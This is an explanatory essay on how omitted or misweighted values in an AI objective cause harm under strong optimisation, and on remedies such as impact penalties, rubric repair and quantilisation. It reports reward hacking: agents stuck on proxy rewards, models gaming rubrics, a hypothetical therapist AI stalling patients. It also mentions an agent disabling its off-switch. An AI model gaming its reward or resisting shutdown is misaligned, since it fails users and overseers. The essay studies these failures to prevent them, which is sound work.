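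## Can a small error in values ruin the outcome under very strong optimisation?

A very powerful optimiser that lacked just one value could make the future nearly worthless. Giving a value slightly the wrong weight usually does limited damage, however strong the optimiser, but in some settings a small error in a reward leads to the worst behaviour available.

### Losing one value

The best-known version of this worry is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* (2009), which argues that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless whatever shapes it has inherited human values in reliable detail. Yudkowsky imagines a mind that has almost every human value except boredom, so it finds one excellent experience and replays it until the end of time. Another mind wants the feelings people enjoy but doesn't care whether they correspond to anything, so it feels that it has made great discoveries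 without making any. A third makes real discoveries but has no conscious experience, so nobody is there to enjoy them.

All three examples are omissions. In Yudkowsky's words, the first mind "left out just this one thing". The boredom example is also a corner solution. If the best experience is worth 100, the next best is worth 99.9 and repetition carries no penalty, switching away from the best experience always lowers the total, so the optimiser never switches.

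The essay sketches this argument without proving it, and Yudkowsky says a full defence would draw on most of his earlier posts. He also admits that he doesn't know whether the third mind is possible. People also disagree about whether all these futures would be worthless. In *An even deeper atheism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith mentions friends who would accept repeated bliss or a life of simulated experiences.

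### Which small differences matter?

Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, objects that Yudkowsky's examples show what happens when a component of value is reduced to zero, which implies little about smaller changes. A face without a nose doesn't look like a face, but nobody concludes that faces are fragile. She asks whether it would be a disaster if an AI valued satisfaction a little too much relative to joy, and says she can't describe any slight difference that would be catastrophic.

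For weighted sums, a short proof supports her. Suppose the true value U is a weighted sum of quantities that can't fall below zero. The proxy P overstates some of the weights by up to a factor of k and understates none. If p is the plan the optimiser chooses and t is the best plan, then

k × U(p) ≥ P(p) ≥ P(t) ≥ U(t)

The first step holds because the proxy doesn't overstate any term by more than a factor of k, the second because the optimiser chose p over t, and the third because the proxy doesn't understate any term. The chosen plan therefore keeps at least 1/k of the best achievable value, no matter how powerful the optimiser is. If satisfaction is weighted 10% too heavily, the loss is at most about 9%. The proof also covers weights that are too low, because only the ratios between weights affect which plan is chosen, and halving one weight changes those ratios in the same way as doubling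 all the others. It doesn't cover omitted values, because their weight is zero and multiplying zero by any factor still gives zero.

The proof doesn't apply to the logarithmic budget, where values can be negative, but a 10% error in the ratio of the weights wastes only about 0.1% of that budget.

Boredom also looks less fragile when it is given the wrong weight than when it is left out. Suppose a million different experiences are worth between 99 and 100 each. A bonus of slightly more than 1 for anything new would make the optimiser try all million before repeating one, even if people would have set the bonus at 20. What counts as new matters more than the size of the bonus. If a measurement error makes the optimiser count a change of wallpaper as a new experience, it can collect the bonus forever by changing the wallpaper.

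Grace suspects that omission is a mistake people make when they write down values from memory, as a child might forget to draw a nose. Systems that learn from data rarely make that mistake with faces. This is a reasonable point about learned objectives, but current training also uses written lists, and the medical rubrics that led a model to ramble included almost nothing about length. Generating a typical face is also easier than finding the image that a face detector scores highest, which may not look like a face. A powerful optimiser does something closer to finding the highest-scoring image.

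### Paperclips and nearly right concepts

Carlsmith reports that Yudkowsky has sometimes made a broader claim, that if you start with an exact specification of worthwhile happiness and begin to alter it, the value of the result falls off rapidly. In Carlsmith's reconstruction of the reasoning, two objectives can agree closely on familiar options, but a stronger optimiser searches a much larger set of options, where the agreement may break down. The option that scores highest on the slightly wrong objective may then be no better, by the right one, than an option picked at random. Carlsmith doesn't consider this argument airtight, because it still needs an explanation of when and why the agreement breaks down.

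Average and total utilitarianism show how a small error in values can ruin the outcome under very strong optimisation. The first ranks outcomes by people's average welfare and the second by the sum of their welfare. The two theories agree on every choice when the number of people is fixed, but they can disagree sharply once the optimiser can change that number.

The argument may prove too much, however. It sets no lower limit on the size of the difference in values, so it seems to imply that any two people would find each other's ideal futures nearly worthless. Carlsmith doubts that human differences are usually so serious, but he does name one pair whose ideals diverge completely. Classical utilitarians, who want more pleasure and less suffering, would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering, would be satisfied with an empty one.

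Negative utilitarianism looks to me like another omission, since it leaves pleasure out. Someone who counted suffering a thousand times as heavily as pleasure would still want the universe full of bliss, as long as the bliss caused no suffering.

Discussions of AI risk often imagine a system that maximises the number of paperclips. Carlsmith thinks this example makes value look more fragile than it may be, because paperclips are so far from what people want that even a mild effort to make them produces little that anyone values. A more relevant case is an AI that tries to be helpful, harmless and honest but has slightly odd concepts of all three. An assistant with an overly literal idea of honesty would still act like an honest assistant in most ordinary conversations. It is unclear how hard it would have to optimise before its behaviour became radically different. The argument that small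 errors ruin the outcome therefore depends more on extreme optimisation when the AI's values are close to human values.

### Maximising a mixture of objectives

A designer who is unsure of the right objective can list several candidates and have the system maximise their sum, weighted by each one's probability. Stuart Armstrong (2019) argues in *When Goodharting is optimal* that, under certain conditions, this is safer than it looks.

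His example is a robot in the middle of a row of three squares. One candidate reward function rewards each turn on the left square, and the other rewards each turn on the right square. If the robot assigns a probability of 51% to the first and 49% to the second, its best policy is to go left and stay there forever, which seems wrong when the probabilities are so close.

But suppose nobody knows yet which reward will turn out to be more probable, and each has an even chance. Committing to one side then gives each reward half of all turns on average. If the robot kept shuttling back and forth, it would spend half its time in the middle, and each reward would get only a quarter of the turns. Supporters of either reward should therefore prefer that the robot commit to one side, even though it will end up ignoring one of the rewards.

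This bargain is fair only if the ideal objective has as good a chance as its rivals. It probably doesn't, because what people want is complicated and learning methods tend to favour simple hypotheses. If each extra bit of description halves a candidate's starting probability, an objective that needs 20 more bits than a crude proxy starts about a million times less probable. Armstrong thinks this is the hardest problem.

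In the extreme case, the ideal objective isn't on the list of candidates. If every candidate leaves out safety, so does every mixture of them. If the ideal objective is on the list, even with a low probability, safety gets some weight, so the omission becomes a misweighting. In the logarithmic budget example, suppose one candidate counts only speed and the other, which is correct, counts speed and safety equally. Giving the correct candidate a probability of 50% wastes 13% of the budget. Giving it 5% wastes 69%, and leaving it off the list wastes the whole budget.

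The candidates must also be on comparable scales. Suppose the right objective has a probability of 95% and runs from 0 to 1, while a rival has a probability of 5% and runs from 0 to 100. The rival can add 5 points to the mixture and the right objective only 0.95, so the optimiser will mostly maximise the rival. Armstrong expects this to happen often, because it is harder to give people flourishing lives than to increase a variable that is supposed to record whether they have them. Rescaling every candidate to run from 0 to 1 solves this, although he notes that all the standard ways of rescaling introduce small distortions.

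Finally, if people's values have diminishing returns, the candidates must have them too. Suppose the value of time on a square is the square root of the share of time the robot spends there. A robot with probabilities of 51% and 49% then spends 52% of its time on the left and 48% on the right, ignoring the time it takes to cross the middle. Armstrong shows that even very slightly diminishing returns keep the robot coming back to both squares. A commenter objected that designers may struggle to infer how fast returns diminish, and that candidates whose returns diminish slowly would dominate the average. The reply was to rescale those candidates too, which limits their influence but doesn't help the designer find the right rate.

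### The shape of the trade-off frontier

When these conditions fail, the damage depends on the shape of the frontier, which is the set of efficient outcomes. Suppose the left square is worth 10 points on the first objective and 0 on the second, the right square is worth 0 on the first and 10 on the second, and the robot can also choose a compromise.

| Value of the compromise on each objective | Shape of the frontier | When the robot chooses the compromise |
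|---|---|---|
| 7 and 7 | Bulges outward | Left objective has 30% to 70% of the weight |
| 5 and 5 | Flat | Only in a tie, at exactly 50% |
| 4 and 4 | Dented inward | Never |

If the compromise is worth 7 and 7, a designer who sets the weight at 65% instead of the correct 50% loses nothing. If it is worth 5 and 5, setting the weight at 51% sends the robot to the left square, where the other objective scores zero.

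The problem is worse when the objectives oppose each other. Suppose moving to the left square adds 10 points to the left objective and subtracts 10 from the right one, and moving to the right square does the reverse. With weights of 51% on the left objective and 49% on the right, going left is worth 0.51 × 10 − 0.49 × 10 = 0.2, and staying in the middle is worth 0. The robot therefore goes left, and if the right objective was the correct one, it scores 10 points lower on that objective than if it had stayed in the middle. Armstrong's example of two opposed objectives is keeping people happy and negative utilitarianism.

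### Rewarding the means as if they were the end

The proof that bounds the damage from wrong weights assumes that no term has the wrong sign. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* shows how bad the outcome can be without that assumption, even when the objective omits nothing.

Its example has three states. In the common state, the system earns nothing and has a small chance ε of getting out at each step. It then reaches an intermediate state, where it loses 1 point per step and can either stay or move on. If it moves on, it reaches the goal, earns M points and returns to the common state. The best policy is to keep moving. Each round trip takes 1/ε steps in the common state and one step in each of the others, so the average reward per step is

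(M − 1) ÷ (1/ε + 2)

With M = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, this is 999 ÷ 102, or about 9.8.

Suppose the proxy gives 50 points for the intermediate state instead of subtracting 1, because reaching it is a sign of progress. Those 50 points are one twentieth of M, the same proportion as in Van Roy's lecture notes on the example, *Reward Learning* (2025). Staying in the intermediate state yields 50 points per step on the proxy, while round trips yield about 10.3. The system therefore stays there forever, and the true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible average.

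The system behaves perfectly when the proxy reward is 9 points, but it stays whenever the proxy reward is above about 9.9 points. An error of about 1% of the final reward is therefore enough to change the policy from the best to the worst.

Strictly, the bonus is a spurious term, and setting the reward back to −1 fixes the behaviour. A genuine misweighting can do nearly as much damage in the same setting. Suppose people do value the intermediate state at 1 point a step, but the proxy gives 10. The system again stays there and earns 1 point a step instead of 9.8, a loss of 90%. This is almost exactly the proof's upper bound for a weight ten times too large. An error of 9 points is small compared with a final reward of 1,000 but large compared with the correct weight of 1, so whether "slightly wrong values" can be ruinous depends partly on how people measure the error.

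Learned rewards can contain this mistake even if nobody chose to add a bonus. People who compare two short clips of behaviour naturally prefer the one that ends closer to success, even if neither has achieved anything yet. The standard learning method assumes they are judging only what happened within each clip. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* proves that, with unlimited comparisons of single steps that link all the states, the learned reward for a state matches its long-run value, apart from a constant. In the example above, the intermediate state's long-run value is only about 11 points below the goal's, although their true rewards differ by 1,001.

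A reward learned in this way produces the worst policy even in mild conditions. If the system needs only two attempts on average to leave the common state, a final reward above 2.3 points is enough to cause this. In the harsher example, with M = 1,000, even a learned reward that blends 98.8% true reward with 1.2% long-run value leads to the same behaviour.

A similar failure occurred in the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent with a learned reward climbed to the top of a ladder on the way to a key and stayed there. The paper also describes a hypothetical AI therapist for people with obsessive compulsive disorder. Therapists often ask such patients to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for longer. If the AI gets a reward for each short success and loses the patient after a cure, it may never move past the one-minute exercise. A responsible developer would notice and fix this,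 but the system might then settle on a different intermediate step. The theorems about severe misalignment cover only the three-state example.

### Errors with heavy tails

The harm from strong optimisation also depends on how common extreme errors are. Suppose each option's score is its true value plus an error, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. An option could score 8 with a value of 4 and an error of 4, or with a value of 0 and an error of 8. The first combination is about nine million times as likely. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* explains that extreme values and extreme errors are both disproportionately improbable: of the points at least 4 standard deviations above the mean, fewer than 1% are 5 or more above it. High scores therefore tend to come partly from value and partly from error.

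Now suppose the probability of a large error falls only with the fourth power of its size. An error of 8 is just 16 times rarer than an error of 4, while a true value of 0 is about 3,000 times as common as a true value of 4. The option with no true value is therefore nearly 200 times as likely as the balanced one.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* estimates how selective an optimiser can safely be. If the score correlates at 0.99 with the true goal and the errors are normally distributed, the optimiser can pick roughly the best option in 50 billion before the relationship weakens seriously. If the errors follow a power law, the paper suggests going no further than the top 14%. Selecting the top 1% safely with such errors would require a correlation of about 0.99995.

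The usual penalty for drifting away from the original language model may not help. A model that gives an answer overrated by a million points to one prompt in 10,000 raises its average reward by 100 while barely changing. If it can find an answer overrated by 100 million points, it needs to give that answer to only one prompt in a million for the same gain. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) cautions that this is only one family of high-scoring policies and that training may lead to a better policy. It adds that a bounded or light-tailed reward prevents the problem.

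Heavy tails can come from either an omission or a misweighting. If the delivery company leaves crashes out of its formula, the error in a plan's score is $50,000 for each crash. If it prices them at $500 each, the error is $49,500 per crash, so the two errors have nearly the same tail. A plan that causes 1,000 crashes is overrated by about $50 million either way. The misweighted formula can still reject that plan, because it subtracts $500,000 for the crashes.

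The basic model of tails does not capture this difference because it assumes that errors are unrelated to true value. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* drops that assumption. Optimisation then favours the outcomes with the most extreme errors, and if those are also the worst outcomes, the expected true value falls without limit.

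## What helps when a value has been left out?

The surest remedy is to find the missing value and add it to the objective. Until then, a designer can reduce the harm by making the system leave other things as they are, revising the objective as the system works, or making the system optimise less hard. All of these have drawbacks, and most of the evidence for them comes from small experiments.

### Why better weights are not enough

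If the delivery company's formula has no term for crashes, two plans that differ only in crashes get the same score, whatever weights the formula puts on minutes and dollars. Accounting for uncertainty about those weights doesn't help, because the plans still tie if the software tries a thousand pairs of weights and takes each plan's average or lowest score.

More data won't break the tie either if none of the software's hypotheses gives any weight to crashes. The software also has no reason to ask anyone which plan is better, because all its hypotheses rate the two equally. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) points out that a well-known method, in which a robot learns a person's reward while helping them, assumes the robot has the right form for that reward. Inverse reward design, which treats a written reward as a clue to the intended one, has the same weakness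 if every reward it considers leaves out crashes.

Some developers train several reward models and use their average or lowest score, so that a mistake in one matters less. This works when the models make different mistakes. If none of them responds to crashes, no combination of them will, and their scores won't differ in a way that reveals the omission. Reward models can easily share an omission because they often learn from the same people's comparisons. An ensemble may still help indirectly, since its members' scores tend to differ on unfamiliar answers, and using the lowest score then discourages strange behaviour in general.

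Judges can share errors too, so adding a second judge may help little. In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) took 1,000 answers that had earned credit in training and had a stronger model delete whatever a particular criterion required, leaving the generic statements. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit for 82.0% of the criteria it had credited before, and GPT-5.4-mini did so for 69.8%. If both started from the same credited criteria, at least 51.8% of the credit would remain even if both judges had to agree. This is measurement error, and a more varied panel might reduce it, since both judges come from OpenAI.

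### Leaving everything else alone

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that an incomplete objective is safe if the system leaves every omitted value unchanged. Any change in how well off people are must then come from the values the objective includes, so if it weights those correctly, a higher score on the objective means people are better off.

In the content feed example, the sum of the squares is limited to 100. Suppose advertising revenue and quality of engagement start at 2 each, and diversity and community well-being at 6 each, for a total of 16. A system that maximises only revenue and engagement lowers the total to 14.1. If it must also hold diversity and well-being at 6, revenue and engagement can rise to only about 3.7 each, but the total rises to 19.5, close to the maximum of 20. Holding unmentioned values at their starting levels is less useful when one starts low, because the system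 then keeps it low.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell admit that it is hard to make a system preserve a long list of things that nobody has written down. Researchers have tried to do it with *impact measures*, which subtract a penalty for changing the world:

task reward − β × (distance from a baseline)

The designer has to choose a baseline and a way to measure distance from it. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, use *relative reachability*, the average fall in how easily the agent can reach each possible state of the world. In a room with two vases, there are four combinations of broken and intact. A robot that breaks one vase can no longer reach two of them, and a robot that breaks both can no longer reach three. A simpler penalty, based only on whether the robot can get back to the baseline, is the same for one broken vase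 as for a hundred.

The baseline is harder to choose. If it is the starting state, the agent has a reason to stop people from changing anything. In one test, a robot had to cross a sushi restaurant where a dish was moving along a belt towards a hungry customer. With relative reachability and this baseline, the robot took the dish off the belt, because eating the sushi would be irreversible.

Another baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had never acted. In a second test, the robot earned a reward for rescuing a vase from the end of a conveyor belt. The vase would have broken without the robot, so an intact vase counted as a deviation from this baseline. The robot took the vase off the belt, collected the reward and put it back to break.

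Krakovna and colleagues avoid both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment, including the later effects of each. This *stepwise* baseline fails when doing nothing would be disastrous. If a self-driving car on a winding road does nothing, it crashes, so it gets no penalty for spilling the passenger's coffee, which the crash would have spilled anyway. Their exact method also compares every pair of states, which is impractical in environments much larger than these grid worlds.

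*Attainable utility preservation*, the method in *Conservative Agency*, replaces the list of states with a set of other goals the agent might have had. The penalty is

Σ |ability to achieve goal i after acting − ability after doing nothing|

The goals can be random because many goals need the same things, so protecting the means to a few random goals often protects the means to the goal people really have. In one test, five random goals were enough. The penalty covers gains in ability as well as losses, because an agent that is about to be switched off could otherwise disable the switch and keep all its abilities without penalty.

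The full method, which used a perfect model of the environment to look ahead, passed all five tests in that paper. An ordinary agent passed two, and relative reachability with the never-acted baseline passed three. Turner and colleagues expect relative reachability to pass all five as well with their choices of baseline and penalty. When they made the penalty too strong, the agent never finished its task.

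In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) then tried the method in SafeLife, a game with billions of states in which an agent builds or removes patterns of living cells. The reward ignores the green patterns, so they stand in for an omitted value. The table compares agents trained the same way with and without the penalty.

| Task | Damage to green patterns | Reward |
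|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | 28% as much | Higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% as much | About the same |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% as much | Lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% as much | 11% higher |

This result is encouraging because the penalty used a single goal, generated automatically from random exploration, but it is also uneven. In two of the tasks, an agent with a cruder penalty for any difference from the starting state did less damage but earned less reward. In the task with randomly appearing cells, the agent with the crude penalty usually earned nothing.

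An impact measure protects a missing value only if harming it changes what the agent can do later. Breaking factory equipment does change this, but a van that injures a cyclist may still be able to deliver parcels as well as before, and a medical answer that misleads a patient takes no options away from the language model that wrote it. *Be Considerate* (2021) notes that attainable utility preservation is based on the agent's own abilities, and describes other proposals that reward an agent for preserving people's control over their situation.

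A penalty can also target harm to the specific people at risk. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studied language-model agents that do favours for one team at the expense of another team that isn't present. Penalising favours that hurt the absent team cut the rate of harm among risky favours from 43.9% to 24.1%, but it also reduced the share of favours granted from 77.5% to 70.5%. This penalty adds the missing value to the objective, so it works only after someone has noticed who is being harmed.

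### Revising the objective along the way

People can also change an incomplete objective before it does much damage. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that this does not guarantee safety if the system can be wasteful. Such a system might destroy a great deal of community well-being for a tiny gain in revenue. In the worst case this happens before anyone can react, so the only safe choice is to switch the system off at once. They therefore assume an *efficient* system, one that lowers an unmentioned value only when doing so frees resources for the values in its proxy.

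Under their Theorem 3, a designer who can include only J values in the proxy should choose those with the highest sensitivity, meaning the most true value gained per unit of resource. Any small change an efficient system makes to raise this proxy also raises true value, because it moves resources from where they do less good to where they do more.

In the content feed, a value's sensitivity is 1 divided by twice its level, so the lowest values are the most sensitive. When revenue and engagement are at 2 and diversity and well-being are at 6, a proxy of revenue and engagement is the right choice. The system first uses up the spare resources, which raises the total from 16 to 19.5, and then starts taking resources from diversity and well-being. If it takes equally from both, the total keeps rising until all four values are at 5 and then falls towards 14.1, so someone has to change the proxy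 before the total starts to fall.

How often people must check depends on how fast the system changes things. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's guarantee requires the system's speed multiplied by the time between checks to stay within the region where the current proxy is safe. In this example, true value keeps rising for about 2.3 units of change after the spare resources run out. A system that moves half a unit a day reaches the turning point in about four and a half days, and one ten times faster reaches it in about 11 hours.

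This method can stop short of the best outcome. If the system takes only from diversity, then revenue, engagement and diversity all reach about 4.6 while well-being is still at 6. No two of the three lowest values then differ in sensitivity, so the guarantee no longer holds, and the total is 19.9. Proposition 5 avoids this problem by combining both remedies. At each check, the designer names the most and the least sensitive values, and the system trades one against the other with everything else fixed. Repeating this leads to the best possible state, given diminishing returns and rising costs.

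In the model, this works because people see the level of every value at each check, including the values missing from the proxy, and know how much each one matters. That assumption is reasonable for crashes, which somebody will report, but much less so for community well-being, which the designers left out because they couldn't measure it. Real revisions can also be slow. Facebook took about three years to go from counting an angry reaction as five likes to counting it as nothing.

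Some losses also happen too fast to correct or can't be undone. If a factory robot breaks expensive equipment, correcting its objective the next day doesn't repair the equipment, so Turner and colleagues see their penalty as a way to keep correction worthwhile. The system must also let people correct its objective, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume but do not prove.

### Finding what is missing

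Sometimes the world already contains evidence of what people value. Rohin Shah and colleagues proposed in 2019 that a robot could learn these values from the state in which it finds a room. As Turner and colleagues summarise this, if there are intact vases, people must have gone out of their way to avoid them, so the robot should too. Dragan (2024), in *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, gives the example of a robot told to clean a room where it finds a house of cards, which would not still be standing if people had been careless with it.

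This can reveal a value that nobody mentioned, but only if the robot has some way to represent it. According to *Conservative Agency*, Shah and colleagues assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, so a robot with no feature for cards can't learn to protect them. Krakovna and colleagues also expect the method to make a robot interfere with ordinary changes, as in the sushi restaurant, because it treats the starting state as the one people want. The method can only find values that have left traces, so a robot can't tell from looking at a room that the owner dislikes being woken at night.

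Dragan, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, said in the same 2024 talk that this worry had faded because language models already contain the information that people probably care about the house of cards. The harder problem is getting that information into the objective. Asking the model is promising but was unreliable at the time. Dragan described a model that was asked whether it would make people merely think they were happy. It answered no when asked to explain its answer, and yes when asked only for a yes or no.

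People can help find a missing value by comparing outcomes that match on everything in the objective. If a safety officer consistently prefers one of two plans that take the same time and cost the same, the company knows the objective is missing something. The officer can say what it is, or rate more plans until a model learns to predict the ratings. The predicted rating then becomes a new term in the objective. The method fails if the officer can't see the difference, for instance because the plans show only a map and a timetable.

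For language models, a judge who rates the whole answer without a rubric can reveal that a value has been left out. In an experiment with incomplete medical rubrics, such judges' ratings showed that accuracy and relevance were falling. A judge may still miss an error that only a specialist would spot, and whole-answer ratings don't identify the missing criterion.

In *Rubric Armor*, Yang and colleagues use this kind of judgment to repair rubrics before training starts. One language model writes a bad answer that is meant to get full marks on the current rubric. A second model checks that it does, and a third looks beyond the rubric to confirm that the answer has a serious defect. Another model then revises the rubric. The revision stands only if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewer agrees that the other valid criteria remain. This repeats for up to seven rounds. For the answer that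 put Paris in Asia, the revised rubric included the missing factual check.

On nine sets of paired answers, the repaired rubrics gave the better answer a higher score 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the original rubrics and 74.0% for the best rival method. The figure fell to 71.7% when the attacker only described possible defects instead of writing an actual bad answer. Rewards based on the repaired rubrics also produced better models in most comparisons, but the size of the benefit varied. On one benchmark, the smallest model's win rate, adjusted for answer length, rose from 15.6% to 24.3% with repaired rubrics and to 18.2% with unrepaired ones. A stronger model's rose from 40.0% to 42.4% with repaired rubrics and to 41.7% with unrepaired ones.

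It isn't clear how much of this comes from restoring omitted values. The average rubric grew only from 4.36 to 4.66 criteria on one benchmark, so many of the repairs may have sharpened vague criteria instead. RubricArmor also needs many model calls for each rubric, and an error by the judge can add a bad criterion. If neither the attacker nor the judge identifies a missing value, the rubric will still lack it.

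MetaRubric revises rubrics during training. It rewrites vague criteria and gives more weight to groups of criteria that the model keeps failing, but every revision must preserve the original requirements. Its revisions therefore can't add a missing value. The formula it uses to combine the scores can, however:

rubric reward = min(criteria score, support) × (1 + quality) ÷ 2

Support measures whether evidence backs the claims in the whole answer, and quality is the lowest of three scores, for relevance, coherence and concision. Suppose a rambling answer scores 0.9 on the criteria, 0.6 on support and 0.4 on quality. Its reward is 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. A focused answer that scores 0.7 on the criteria, 0.95 on support and 0.9 on quality gets 0.7 × 0.95, or about 0.67, even though it meets fewer criteria. A formula like this would have addressed much of what went wrong with the medical rubrics.

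Fan and Yoon report that one small model trained this way scored 13.0% for accuracy on a hard medical benchmark, compared with 10.6% under ordinary rubric training. A different training algorithm reached 13.3% without MetaRubric. Removing the checks on evidence lowered the score by 1.2 points, but no experiment removed the quality factor, so its contribution is unknown. Fan and Yoon trained each configuration only once.

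### Optimising less

Employers who can't measure an important part of a job often do better with a weak bonus than a strong one. AI developers can likewise limit how hard a system pursues an incomplete objective, even if they don't know what the objective leaves out.

The simplest remedy is to stop training early. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo et al., 2026) trained models on medical and science rubrics with a cheap judge. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge also graded the models' answers to other questions, using separate rubrics. In the largest medical run, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, averaging 28.2% over steps 400 to 600, while the cheap judge's score kept rising, to 72%. Stopping at the peak would have avoided the decline, but a developer can find the peak only with a measure that responds to what the reward leaves out. In this study that measure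 was the stronger judge, which cost 20 times as much as the cheap one.

Another way is the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. If training fully optimises the reward minus this penalty, the new probability of each answer is proportional to

original probability × e^(reward ÷ β)

Two answers with the same reward therefore keep their original odds. If a short answer was three times as likely as a rambling one before training, it is still three times as likely afterward. The penalty preserves an omitted value as long as sacrificing that value doesn't increase the reward. If the rambling answer gets 0.1 more reward, its odds rise by a factor of 2.7 when β is 0.1, and by a factor of about 22,000 when β is 0.01. A large β limits this shift but also blocks improvements that people want, as a related penalty did in the COVID simulation.

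*Quantilisation*, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, limits optimisation by picking at random from a top-scoring fraction of actions instead of always taking the highest-scoring one. For example, a system might pick from the top-scoring tenth of the plans that human dispatchers would produce. It would then choose any given plan at most ten times as often as the dispatchers would. If the dispatchers' plans cause one crash every 1,000 days on average, the system's plans would cause at most one every 100 days on average, even though its score ignores crashes.

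This limit covers every harm the designer forgot, as long as the dispatchers rarely cause it. But the software can never find a plan the dispatchers wouldn't have thought of. Making the software more selective weakens the protection, since choosing from the top millionth of plans could make a forgotten harm a million times as common.

Rubric Dropout changes the target instead of limiting the search. At each training step it removes a random 30% to 50% of a rubric's criteria, the same ones for every answer to a question so that scores remain comparable. A trick that satisfies one criterion, such as opening every answer with a tidy summary, then raises the score only when that criterion is kept. With half the criteria removed, the largest model's average late in training rose from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science.

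Dropout slowed the decline but didn't prevent it. After its peak, the science score fell by 16.4 points, compared with 21.5 without dropout. In medicine the best scores during training were almost equal, 31.5% and 31.2%, so a developer who could spot the peak would have gained little from dropout. Removing 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than removing none, probably because too few remained to cover what matters. Giving more weight instead to the criteria on which answers differed most also did worse than leaving the rubric unchanged.

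Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria repeat the same requirement and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three are removed only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried removing similar criteria together, and reported that this beat ordinary dropout by 0.8 to 2.8 points in every setting.

These differences are small compared with the variation between runs. The 2.8-point gain comes from the medium-sized model in medicine, the only setting run twice. The two runs with ordinary dropout averaged 26.2% and 23.1%, and training without dropout averaged 23.2%, so only one dropout run showed a benefit. The science results for the largest model are stronger evidence, but they come from one run of each kind. Neither form of dropout can add a criterion, so if every version of the rubric ignores a value, the reward still gives the model no incentive to protect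 it.

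## What helps when the weights are wrong?

A wrong weight is usually easier to repair than a missing value, because people can say which of two outcomes they prefer and an algorithm can infer the weight from their answers. If nobody can settle the weight, giving each value diminishing returns or a required minimum can limit the damage. Several recent methods adjust the weights automatically during training, but they mostly speed up learning and don't measure what people care about.

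### Asking people to trade one value for another

Suppose the delivery company doubts that $500 is the right price for a crash. It shows its safety officer pairs of yearly plans that cost the same. In each pair, one plan saves more minutes but has one more crash.

| Extra minutes saved | Officer prefers | Value of avoiding a crash |
|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | Fewer crashes | Over 40,000 minutes |
| 160,000 | More minutes | 40,000 to 160,000 minutes |
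| 80,000 | Fewer crashes | 80,000 to 160,000 minutes |
| 120,000 | More minutes | 80,000 to 120,000 minutes |

At 50 cents a minute, the last range is $40,000 to $60,000. After four answers, the error has fallen from a factor of 100 to at most 20%.

Real answers are less consistent. Methods that learn from comparisons usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that someone prefers A to B is

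1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

People then make more mistakes when two options are close, and the algorithm looks for the weights that best fit all the answers together.

Comparisons can't determine the relative weight of two values if none of them involves giving up some of one value to get more of the other. Suppose the officer always prefers fewer crashes when the minutes are equal, and more minutes when the crashes are equal. Even a thousand such answers would be as consistent with a price of $5 per crash as with $5 million.

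Developers of language models often collect comparisons like these. *Preference Orchestrator* (2025) describes the typical approach, in which people compare answers on each objective separately, each objective gets its own reward model, and the weights for adding the scores come from somewhere else. Sometimes nobody really chooses the weights. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) mentions a system that scores politeness, meaningfulness, actionability and safety, and gives each a weight of 1.

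Equal weights favour the differences people agree about most reliably, because that agreement is what the scores reflect, and people can agree almost unanimously about a difference that hardly matters. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of 1 point means that 73% of judges prefer the higher-scoring answer, and a gap of 4.6 points means that 99% do. If 99% of judges find one answer more polite and 73% find the other safer, equal weights favour the polite answer by 4.6 points to 1. Asking the judges to choose between a polite answer and a safe one in a few comparisons would show which they prefer.

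### Treating the written reward as evidence

A system that can't ask anyone still has the reward that its designer wrote. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat that reward as a clue to what the designer wanted. They assume that designers choose rewards that work well in the situations they test. The probability of the written weights, given some true weights, is then proportional to

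e^(β × true value of the behaviour that the written weights produce in testing)

where a larger β means a more reliable designer. The system works backwards from this to find which true weights are plausible.

In one set of experiments, a designer tests a robot on maps of dirt and grass, with a reward for reaching a target quickly and staying off the grass. The robot then has to cross a map that is 5% lava. Any weight on lava would have led to the same behaviour in the tests, so the written reward gives no evidence about the right weight for lava. The robot samples many plausible sets of weights and takes the route whose worst score across them is highest. On simple maps, it reliably avoided the lava.

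The delivery company could do the same. Suppose it priced crashes at $500 but tested the software only on routes with equal crash rates, so any price from $500 to $100,000 is plausible. A plan that gains $800 a day and causes a crash every twenty days is worth between −$4,200 and +$775 a day. The current plan scores zero, so cautious software would keep it.

This caution also blocks improvements. A plan that costs $100 more a day and prevents a crash every twenty days is worth between −$75 and +$4,900 a day. The software rejects it because it might lose $75 a day, although it would gain $2,400 a day at the true price. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that their robot would avoid an unexpected pot of gold. They suggest using the remaining uncertainty to decide what to ask the designer, which leads back to trade-off questions.

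How much the method helps with a forgotten value depends on which features the robot has. On the simple maps the robot had a sensor for lava, so the apparent omission was a weight that nobody had tested. In a harder version it had no lava sensor, only 50 raw measurements whose typical values differed between terrains. It still avoided lava, because some plausible weights on those measurements would penalise lava. It did worse when it saw only the output of a classifier built to recognise dirt, grass and targets.

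Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say the method needs at least one candidate reward that reasonably approximates the true one. Their candidates are all weighted sums of the robot's features. If the robot recorded terrain only as amounts of red, green and blue, probably no weighted sum would come close to the true reward.

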